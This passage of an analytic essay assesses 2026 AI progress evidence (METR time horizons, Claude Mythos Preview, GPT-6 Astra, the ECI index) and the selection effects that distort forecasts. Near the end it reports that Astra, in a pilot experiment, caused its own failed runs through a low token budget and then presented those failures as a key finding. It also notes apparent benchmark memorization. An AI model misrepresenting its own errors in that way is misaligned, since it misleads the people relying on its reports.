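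By November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. That is very close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess, but it doesn't vindicate the January forecast, because both forecasts were about the kind of software tasks in METR's old suite. METR had warned since May that the old suite couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. A time horizon forecast has to specify the tasks if it is to be graded, and even then the test may run out of difficult tasks before the deadline.

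Cotra also raised a more basic problem. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces that people can do in parallel. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, divide up projects, and keep good enough records, they might be able to make progress on projects of almost any length. The time horizon could then grow from weeks to years with little improvement in the underlying model. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But to the extent that it does, an explosive rise in the time horizon would be weaker evidence of a fast takeoff than it looks.

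### METR's November 2026 tasks

METR's November update extended its task suite, which had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 failed. The update added tasks that should take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. The longer tasks address the worst problem with the Opus estimates, because METR can again test the best models on tasks they fail.

Adding long tasks still improves any single comparison only to a limited extent. Halving the sampling error takes roughly four times as many long tasks. If METR had halved that error for both Opus models, the likelihood ratio for the jump would have been about 2 with independent errors, or 1.4 after allowing for launch timing and other factors. Human times also become harder to check as tasks get longer, since few people will spend a week on a timed exercise. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether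 difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond the old range. If it levels off over some range, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, models could appear to jump from one-day tasks to tasks of several days with only modest gains in ability.

The more open-ended tasks bear more directly on takeoff speed. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization problems. Models are also improving on work that is harder to score, but from a lower level. For example, they did worse than people when METR asked them to grade philosophical arguments. These results are hard to convert into hours, so they are unlikely to get as much attention as the chart.

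The update also puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, almost exactly the faster of the two trends in the calculation. That estimate is based on many models, so it deserves far more weight than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A forecaster who now treats the faster trend as settled should already put the probability of fast takeoff near the 39% cap, and another release that fits that trend should barely change that probability.

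## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: one jump or a faster trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It gave only selected partners access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On an index that Anthropic compiles mostly from its own tests, Mythos Preview scored far above the trend line of earlier Claude models. Forecasters had to decide whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. The difference matters for takeoff speed because a feedback loop in AI research should produce a lasting increase in the pace of progress, while one large training run might not.

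### Eight months of progress in two

The title of the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) comes from a calculation in the model's system card, the testing report a company publishes with a model. Anthropic plotted its best models' scores over time and fitted one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace equal 8.6 months at the old pace.

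The two ratios describe nearly the same rise. A pace of 28.8 points a year over the 4.4 months after Opus 4.5 adds up to 10.6 points, and 67.4 points a year over the two months after Opus 4.6 adds up to 11.3. The second ratio is much higher mainly because it spreads the rise over less time. According to a later and more useful figure from Anthropic, quoted by a commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through Opus 4.6. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

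The essay also converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6. In May, METR estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Growth from 12 to 16 hours in two months would be unremarkable, but 16 hours was the most that METR's old tasks could measure reliably. Barry also pointed out that METR had tested an early version of the model that was notably less capable than the one Anthropic announced.

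Before METR's result, Donahue (2026) had also predicted about 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, by comparing the horizons of 14 recent models with their scores on public benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, had expected around 40. METR's interval includes both figures and excludes only the 87-hour prediction, which might have been more accurate for the finished model.

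### Turning many benchmarks into one number

Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch's ECI, which uses a method that Ho and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method resembles one from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Every model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and every benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

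$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

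Nobody knows any of these values in advance. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores.

Scores near 100% provide little information. With ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to 0.6 points of capability, but a rise from 94% to 97% corresponds to 3.5 points. A few badly written questions could cause or prevent the second rise. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is one reason the error bars on its score were large.

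The choice of benchmarks can also shift a model's apparent progress by months. Suppose a model scores 80% on coding tests and 60% on mathematics tests, all with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. It would score 161 on an index with three coding tests for every mathematics test, and about 156 if the proportions were reversed. At 13.6 points a year, that difference amounts to more than four months of progress. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch publishes versions of its index for single fields to show this effect.

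Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests connect the two sets of data, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.2 on Epoch's index and about 152.5 on Anthropic's. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used the ones its staff regularly track, which it acknowledges is a selection effect.

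### Near the trend on the public scale

Epoch had no official score for Mythos Preview in the weeks after the announcement. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) used public results and Epoch's code to estimate a score of 160.4. That is about one month ahead of the trend for all companies' models, with a range from one month behind to nearly four months ahead. Replacing a questionable coding test and adding some missing benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, two months ahead of the trend. Converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale gave 161.

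The questionable test was SWE-bench Verified, on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had found at least 16.4% of its problems to be faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones, which suggests it remembered some answers from training. Anthropic said memorization wasn't the main reason for the model's improvement on this family of tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a separate and better test, the model was about three months ahead, but Anthropic's estimates of memorization were even higher there.

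Mythos Preview can be five months ahead of one trend and one or two months ahead of the other because Anthropic's chart includes only Claude models, and Anthropic had been behind its rivals on Epoch's index. A company that catches up will look as if it has accelerated even if the industry's best models are improving at the old rate. *How good is Mythos?* also notes that it dates Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their general release, which makes Mythos Preview look slightly further ahead.

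Some of the most impressive results look smaller next to those of the models released just before and after. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had reached step 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterward, completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Pooling several such tests, *How good is Mythos?* put the model less than a month ahead of the trend in hacking.

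That estimate is probably too low. Several of the tests used the weaker early version, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead on an index of hacking skills, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview seems to have made a real leap in hacking and a much smaller one in general ability.

### Four explanations

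Mythos Preview may simply have been larger than usual. It cost about five times as much to use as earlier Claude models, and Todd infers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it may have been about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months, so this would be a one-time jump rather than a faster trend. In the discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter calculated that the time horizon was now doubling every 24 days. Another replied that we should expect a model with a step change in size to depart from the trend.

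The slope would change if research itself had become faster, most importantly because AI was doing more of it. Anthropic denied that this explained the jump. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, though it declined to publish the details. A human discovery can also cause a level shift, but the slope would change if similar discoveries kept coming at a faster rate.

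In a survey, Anthropic's staff said they felt about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt thinks a true fourfold gain would multiply the pace by about 1.75, but he estimates that labor productivity actually rose by a factor of only 1.6. Todd estimates that a gain of that size would multiply the pace by about 1.2. The survey covered help from Mythos Preview, but most of the work of building it had relied on weaker models.

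The company might also have tuned the model to its own benchmarks, deliberately or by training it on the kinds of task its staff track. The high score could also be chance. A standard error of 2 points is reasonable for an index like this, since Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* runs from 151.5 to 158.4. A gap of 5.8 points would then be almost three standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as luck. If the standard error were 3 points, the gap would be about two standard errors, which is easier to attribute to luck because people were always going to discuss whichever release stood out most.

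Todd's own list of explanations, from the spring of 2026, included the possibility that AI was acquiring general skills, such as planning and correcting its mistakes, that would make time horizons grow ever faster. It had no separate entry for tuning. He thought chance and an unusually large training run were the most plausible explanations but ruled nothing out. He planned to watch METR's horizon at 80% success and whether the next one or two big releases were above the trend. He also looked at the leading companies' combined revenue, which had grown 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth had sped up largely because Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, had become a bigger part of the total.

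The explanations differ mainly in what they predict for later models.

| Explanation | Next model of the same size | Next smaller model | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Keeps the lead over the old line | On the old line | Show the gain |
| Faster research | Widens the lead | Above the old line | Show the gain |
| Tuning | Keeps the lead on the tuned tests | May share it on those tests | Show less of it |
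| Chance | Falls back toward the old line | On the old line | Show less of it |

### What the first point can't tell

After a level shift, every later score is a fixed amount $J$ above the old line. After a slope change, the gap starts at zero and keeps growing. If the old pace is $b$ and the new pace is $r$ times as fast, the gap after a time $t$ is $(r-1)\,b\,t$. So both hypotheses predict exactly the same score for Mythos Preview whenever

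$$J = (r-1)\,b\,t$$

With $J$ at 5.8 points and $b$ at 13.6 points a year, a doubled pace fits the score if it began 5.1 months before the release, in early November 2025, and a tripled pace fits if it began in the second half of January. The forecaster can choose the size of the jump or the date of the change after seeing the score, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is about 1.

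The position of Opus 4.6 slightly favors a single jump over a faster trend. If the pace had doubled in November, Opus 4.6 should have been about 3.5 points above the old line, but Anthropic's line runs through the models up to and including Opus 4.6. This evidence is weak because the error is 2 points. A forecaster may also have thought one of the two explanations more plausible beforehand. That preference belongs in the prior, and Mythos Preview's score gives no reason to change it.

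Later releases do separate the hypotheses. Suppose comparable models come out every two months, and call the extra gain per release under the slope change $\delta$. If the pace has doubled, $\delta$ is 2.3 points. The score of Mythos Preview is itself uncertain, so the forecaster has to estimate the starting level along with everything else. If the scores land exactly on the faster trend, then after $n$ later releases with an error of $s$ the likelihood ratio in its favor is

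$$R = \exp\left(\frac{\delta^2\, n(n+1)(n+2)}{24\,s^2}\right)$$

With an error of 2 points, the ratio is 1.4 after one release, 3.6 after two and 25 after three. So the one or two releases Todd planned to watch next could have provided only modest evidence that the pace had doubled. The table shows how many releases it takes to reach a ratio of at least 20.

| New pace | Error of 2 points | Error of 3 points |
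|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old one | 3 releases (6 months) | 5 releases (10 months) |
| 1.5 times the old one | 6 releases (12 months) | 7 releases (14 months) |

The wait is longest for the moderate speedups that people find most believable. Real scores will also scatter around the trend, so some forecasters would have to wait even longer and others would be misled in the meantime.

### Tests for a bend in the trend

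Nine days after the announcement, Epoch AI published a test for acceleration on four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two indices it had built from mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML. Mythos Preview did not yet have an official ECI score or METR time horizon, so the test concerned an earlier change in the trend. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

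A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, even when it is fitting noise. Epoch therefore tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months. It then added one more release, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. It also checked whether leaving out some of the data changed the ranking of the curves.

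On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep, which suggests that Mythos Preview could also reflect both. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted these measures nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't establish the exact growth rate.

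WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* seems to contradict Epoch, because it found that four curves fitted METR's results about equally well. Besides steady doubling (a straight line) and accelerating growth (a quadratic), it tried a power law, which allows growth to speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve, which levels off. The average forecast for when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time was September 2028 for the straight line, January 2028 for the power law and November 2027 for the quadratic, while the saturating curve almost never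 reached that level.

The two analyses are compatible because they cover different periods. The reanalysis used mainly models released since the bend that Epoch detected. Adding older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. So the data show that progress sped up in 2024, but they couldn't show whether it was still speeding up when Mythos Preview arrived. The straight line and the quadratic also give different forecasts for month-long tasks, but their 95% ranges overlap for seven months of 2028, so even the date when models first manage such tasks might not decide between them.

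### The releases after April

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model, nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored only 1.0 point above the old line. If better research methods produced the whole 5.8-point jump and Opus 4.7 had the full benefit of them, it should also have scored 5.8 points above the line, whereas if size alone produced the jump, it should have scored on the line. With an error of 2 points, the likelihood ratio is about 16 in favor of size, so forecasters could learn more about the cause of the jump from Opus 4.7 than from Mythos Preview. But if Opus 4.7 came too early to get more than half of the benefit, the ratio is only 1.4.

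Other releases in the next two months were also consistent with one jump rather than a faster trend. In late May, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Claude Mythos 5 improved only modestly on hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch. GPT-5.5 had meanwhile matched Mythos Preview on several outside tests, so chance or tuning is unlikely to explain all of Mythos Preview's gain.

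By November, a jump alone no longer seemed enough to explain the scores. In its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of scores on Anthropic's index, which covers the later models and a few unreleased ones. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast fitted well. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR considers the cause uncertain.

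Public releases alone would only weakly support a faster trend over a single jump. Anthropic announced Mythos models in April, June and November. If their scores fell exactly on a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one, the likelihood ratio favoring that line over a pure level shift would be about 5, assuming an error of 2 points. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very big, and that the bend might be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

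The most extreme interpretation of the April jump, that time horizons had begun to double every month, has turned out to be wrong. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that at that rate, by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The essay called this unlikely and said the jump was probably an outlier. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months in METR's results for 2024 and 2025. Measured by time horizon, the industry's best models were improving quickly but hardly any faster than before Mythos Preview.

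Anthropic's pace can increase while the industry's stays steady. nostalgebraist (2026) observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's pace on the public ECI roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale training of reasoning models paid off later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's faster trend would then be real and lasting, but AI speeding up AI research would not be the cause.

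dprkay expected a jump with Mythos Preview and then a moderate acceleration from using the model inside Anthropic. But such an effect should take a while to show, so dprkay thinks the fitted lines make sense only if the acceleration started with Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A new training method that matured that autumn and coding agents that became useful that autumn would both have made Anthropic's line steeper from about the same date, so further points on the line can't reveal which of them did it.

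## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: which scores get noticed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It scored 99.9% on one test, up from 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a well-known index of general ability, it scored no higher than Sol. The first result alone would probably have moved a forecaster toward expecting a fast takeoff, and the second alone would have moved them away from it.

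### Astra's scores side by side

The 99.9% comes from ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and goals by playing. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both models came out in April, less than five months before Astra.

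ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on the same semi-private set of games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (or scaffold), which carries forward only the notes that a model saves. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

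The harness affects other models' scores too. The Decoder attributes Sol's low score to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the two features the adapter uses. If those features also tripled Sol's 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, a July model, scored 30.2% but cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

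OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra scored 97.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Sol scored 83.0%. These percentages fit a test of 41 problems, of which Astra would have solved 40, Fable 5.1 36 and Sol 34.

The broad indices moved much less. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra first on the ECI with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, based on data from two days before the launch, implied a score of 165.3 on September 3, with a 90% interval for the next record from 162.0 to 170.8. The trend rises 14 points a year, so Astra was less than three weeks ahead of it. Even that may overstate its lead, because Epoch refits all the scores together as data arrive, and Sol's score has risen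 by about a point since then. On launch day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both Astra and Sol 61 on the company's Intelligence Index.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | – | – | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | – | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| ECI | 162 | 164 | 166 |
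| Artificial Analysis index, September 3 | 61 | 66 | 61 |

### What OpenAI and the press led with

OpenAI opened its announcement with the FrontierMath score, the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On launch day it also put charts of five tests near the top, and Astra's median gain over Sol on those five was 23 points. The capability tables further down have 33 rows with scores for both models. The median gain across those rows is 7 points, and on a third of them the gain is less than 3 points. OpenAI also published unflattering results, such as 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam against 65.0% for Fable 5.1, but put them lower on the page.

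Journalists and bloggers emphasized different results. TNW's launch story (2026) compared 99.9% with 7.8%, a comparison it later corrected. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, also called the 99.9% the most impressive result, though he noted that Fable 5 had no published score on the test. Buntz (2026) led with the lower figure in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a French report from the next day, opened with independent evaluators' finding of no major advance.

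### A sudden rise from steady growth

The disagreement between ARC-AGI-3 and the ECI is partly arithmetic. In the ECI's formula, scores on a benchmark follow a logistic curve as capability grows, and the benchmark's slope determines how steep the curve is. The slope is high when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others.

Suppose capability grows by 14 points over a year, and three benchmarks all have a difficulty of 160. The slopes of the first two are Epoch's estimates for WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI, and the third slope is invented.

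| Month | Capability | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.21 | Slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 153 | 36% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 156.5 | 43% | 32% | 6% |
| 6 | 160 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 163.5 | 57% | 68% | 94% |
| 12 | 167 | 64% | 81% | 99.6% |

Someone who watched only the last column would see almost no change for three months, then two huge jumps, then a plateau, even though capability rose by 3.5 points every quarter.

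ARC-AGI-3 behaved much like the last column. A logistic curve becomes a straight line if we replace each score with the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On that scale GPT-5.5's 0.43% is −5.4, Sol's 7.8% is −2.5 and Astra's 62.7% is 0.5. The step from GPT-5.5 to Sol was about as large as the step from Sol to Astra. The first took eleven weeks and the second eight, so progress sped up somewhat, but far less than one would guess from gains of 7 and 55 percentage points. The ECI rose by about 7 points from GPT-5.5 to Astra, so the slope is roughly 0.8.

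ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This leaves few partial successes, which would explain such a steep slope. The logistic curve is still only an approximation here, since the benchmark also rewards using few actions. General ability doesn't fully determine scores either. Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol only 7.8%, although their ECI scores were within a point of each other.

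With a slope of 0.8, a score rises from 5% to 95% over 7.4 points of capability. That is about six months of progress at 14 points a year, or three months at twice that pace. Both sides of the takeoff dispute should therefore expect the score to shoot up at some point, and they disagree only about when and how quickly. A sudden rise by itself has a likelihood ratio near 1. Its date could be informative, but only to someone who had estimated the test's difficulty beforehand.

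### The best of twenty results

Noise can also make a release look exceptional if people notice only its best result. Suppose a model is exactly on trend, and 20 benchmarks each measure its distance from the trend with an independent, unbiased error of one standard deviation. The chance that all 20 results fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^{20}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single one does. If $\varphi$ is the bell curve's density, the best result is on average

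$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 20\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{19}\,dz \approx 1.87$$

standard deviations above the trend. With 5 benchmarks the figure is about 1.2, and with 100 it is about 2.5.

One correction is to ask how often the *best* of 20 results would be this good. A single result has a 1-in-160 chance of being at least 2.5 standard deviations above the trend, but the chance that at least one of 20 will be is about 12%, which is unremarkable.

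A forecaster needs a likelihood ratio, though, and it has to use the same logic. Suppose that under a faster trend every result would be higher by $\mu$ standard deviations on average. If the best of 20 results is $z$, the ratio in favor of the faster trend is

$$R = e^{\mu z - \mu^2/2}\left(\frac{\Phi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(z)}\right)^{19}$$

The exponential is the ratio for a benchmark chosen at random. The rest of the formula corrects for the other 19 results being lower. With $\mu$ at 0.5 and a best result of 1.9, the uncorrected ratio is 2.3 and the corrected one is 0.8. The correction turns the result from decent evidence for the faster trend into slight evidence against it, because under that trend the best of 20 should have been even better.

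Looking at all the results is far more informative. If the average of the 20 is 0.5, exactly what the faster trend predicts, the ratio is about 12. (Real benchmarks share some of their errors. This makes the average less informative, but it also makes the best result less extreme. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the trend.)

A model can also really be better at some tasks than others. If the true distances from the trend have variance $\tau^2$ and the measurement errors have variance $s^2$, the best estimate of a true distance is the measured distance times $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$. When the two variances are equal, a model that scored 10 points above trend on its best benchmark is probably about 5 points above trend.

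Noise can't plausibly explain Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, so the score reflects a real change. It doesn't show that Astra's other abilities changed as much.

### Where selection enters

Companies can choose which settings to report as well as which tests. OpenAI published each model's highest score across effort levels, which control how much the model thinks before it answers. This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra's six runs with the adapter averaged 98.3%, but the choice of harness changed the score by 37 points.

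Because Astra might have seen ExploitBench's old software flaws during training, OpenAI also built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's score is far below the 100% at the top of the page, but the comparison with Sol is more impressive.

Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five metrics had changed after publication, according to TNW. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The test has 41 problems, so the highest and lowest of those scores differ by four problems, which is as large as Astra's lead over the highest. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to describe a company rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely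 shift in the last hours before a launch. In either case, a company with several defensible numbers will tend to publish a favorable one.

A company can also leave a test out. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* notes that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. Astra rated about 80 Elo points below Sol on Artificial Analysis's adapted version of the test. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the omission, but forecasters should assume that a missing score was probably not outstanding.

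Private testing has a similar effect when a company tries several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. According to TNW, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an internal build, and Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged them. Even without fudging, if a company tests ten equally good versions with an error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Retesting the top-scoring version on new questions removes the bias.

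Timing matters because companies like to launch when they have a record to announce. Epoch AI's trend line uses only models that set a record at release, 13 of them since September 2024, so it favors models whose scores benefited from measurement error. This hardly affects the slope as long as the number of contenders stays about the same. But if the number of comparable models competing for each record rose from 5 to 20, luck would add another 0.7 standard deviations of measurement error to the leader's score. With a standard deviation of 2 points on the ECI, that would look like more than a month of extra progress.

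Readers then choose among the results they see. Someone who remembers only the rise to 99.9% has picked the largest of OpenAI's 33 gains.

### Selection toward disappointment

The same arithmetic applies to bad results, so the worst of 20 unbiased results is on average 1.9 standard deviations below the trend. After a much-hyped launch, some people will be interested in that result too. "No gain over Sol" was an obvious candidate for such a result, but it depended on which tests were chosen.

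The scores tied at 61 because Astra's gains and losses offset each other. Artificial Analysis found that Astra had improved by 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by about 80 Elo points on long office projects, but had got worse at the GDPval tasks, customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index the day after the launch and again soon afterwards. The later revision put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1, and Sol at 47. The models had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had added harder tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a version of AutomationBench, both of which OpenAI had charted at the top of its page.

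Removing what models have mastered keeps a test useful but can also hold its scores down. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because models had saturated it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own daily work and removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Both decisions are sensible, but if testers keep removing such tasks, the scores will understate progress.

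### What an average can hide

A forecaster who looked only at the ECI would miss how much Astra's performance varies by field. Its overall score of 166 combines a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks with 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167, according to Lee. The gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress and is unlikely to be a fluke. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported the opposite profile for Claude models.

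Some striking results don't appear in any average. For more than a decade, the best proven bound on small prime gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. A correct proof can't be produced by picking the best of many noisy scores, but the ECI gives a model no credit for one.

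A result also counts for more when it contradicts what people expected. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hypothesized that AI would keep needing more actions than people to solve a new game. Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels, which is good evidence against the hypothesis regardless of how the ECI changed.

The most relevant result for takeoff speed may be an unflattering one. Hong and colleagues graded Astra and Fable 5.1 on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and each met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much the models it was testing could write) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This was a small piece of AI research,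 and Astra failed at judgment, which matters for takeoff and which mathematics benchmarks hardly test. Hong (2026) later found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newer models still fell short of the employee standard, although they topped the ECI.

### Choosing the measures before a release

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by deciding before the launch which scores will count. They should pick a specific version of one broad index, and one or two narrower tests for which the fast and slow takeoff hypotheses predict different results. For each, they should write down the harness, the effort level and the score they expect under each hypothesis. They can then apply the full likelihood ratios to those results. For any other score they notice, they should apply the correction for the best of $n$ results, with $n$ at least as large as the number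 of scores in the company's tables.

For Astra, the broad index could have been the ECI. The expected score on September 3 was 165.3 if progress had stayed at 14 points a year, and 168.6 if the pace had doubled after the release of Fable 5 on June 9. Astra scored 166, and Epoch's interval implies an error of about 2.7 points, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.65 for the doubled pace over the steady one. With the 0.6 / 0.4 link between trend and takeoff, a 30% belief in fast takeoff should have fallen to about 28%.

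For the narrower test, a forecaster could have used Epoch's pilot experiment and predicted whether the model would notice its own mistake. Hardly anyone would have listed a theorem about prime numbers in advance. A forecaster impressed by the theorem can still write down how likely each hypothesis makes a similar result from the next release.

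## METR's study of Anthropic, November 2026: evidence that moved forecasters more than a release

Epoch's test of Astra on its own daily work gave outsiders a small sample of how well AI does AI research. On November 5, 2026, METR published a much larger body of evidence from inside Anthropic, and forecasters reacted strongly. In August, Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder had been January 2030. Five days after METR's study, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone, in 2027. By comparison, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved their Automated Coder forecasts by about a year and a half after several releases, including Claude Opus 4.6, and some changes to their method.

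### Eleven weeks inside the company

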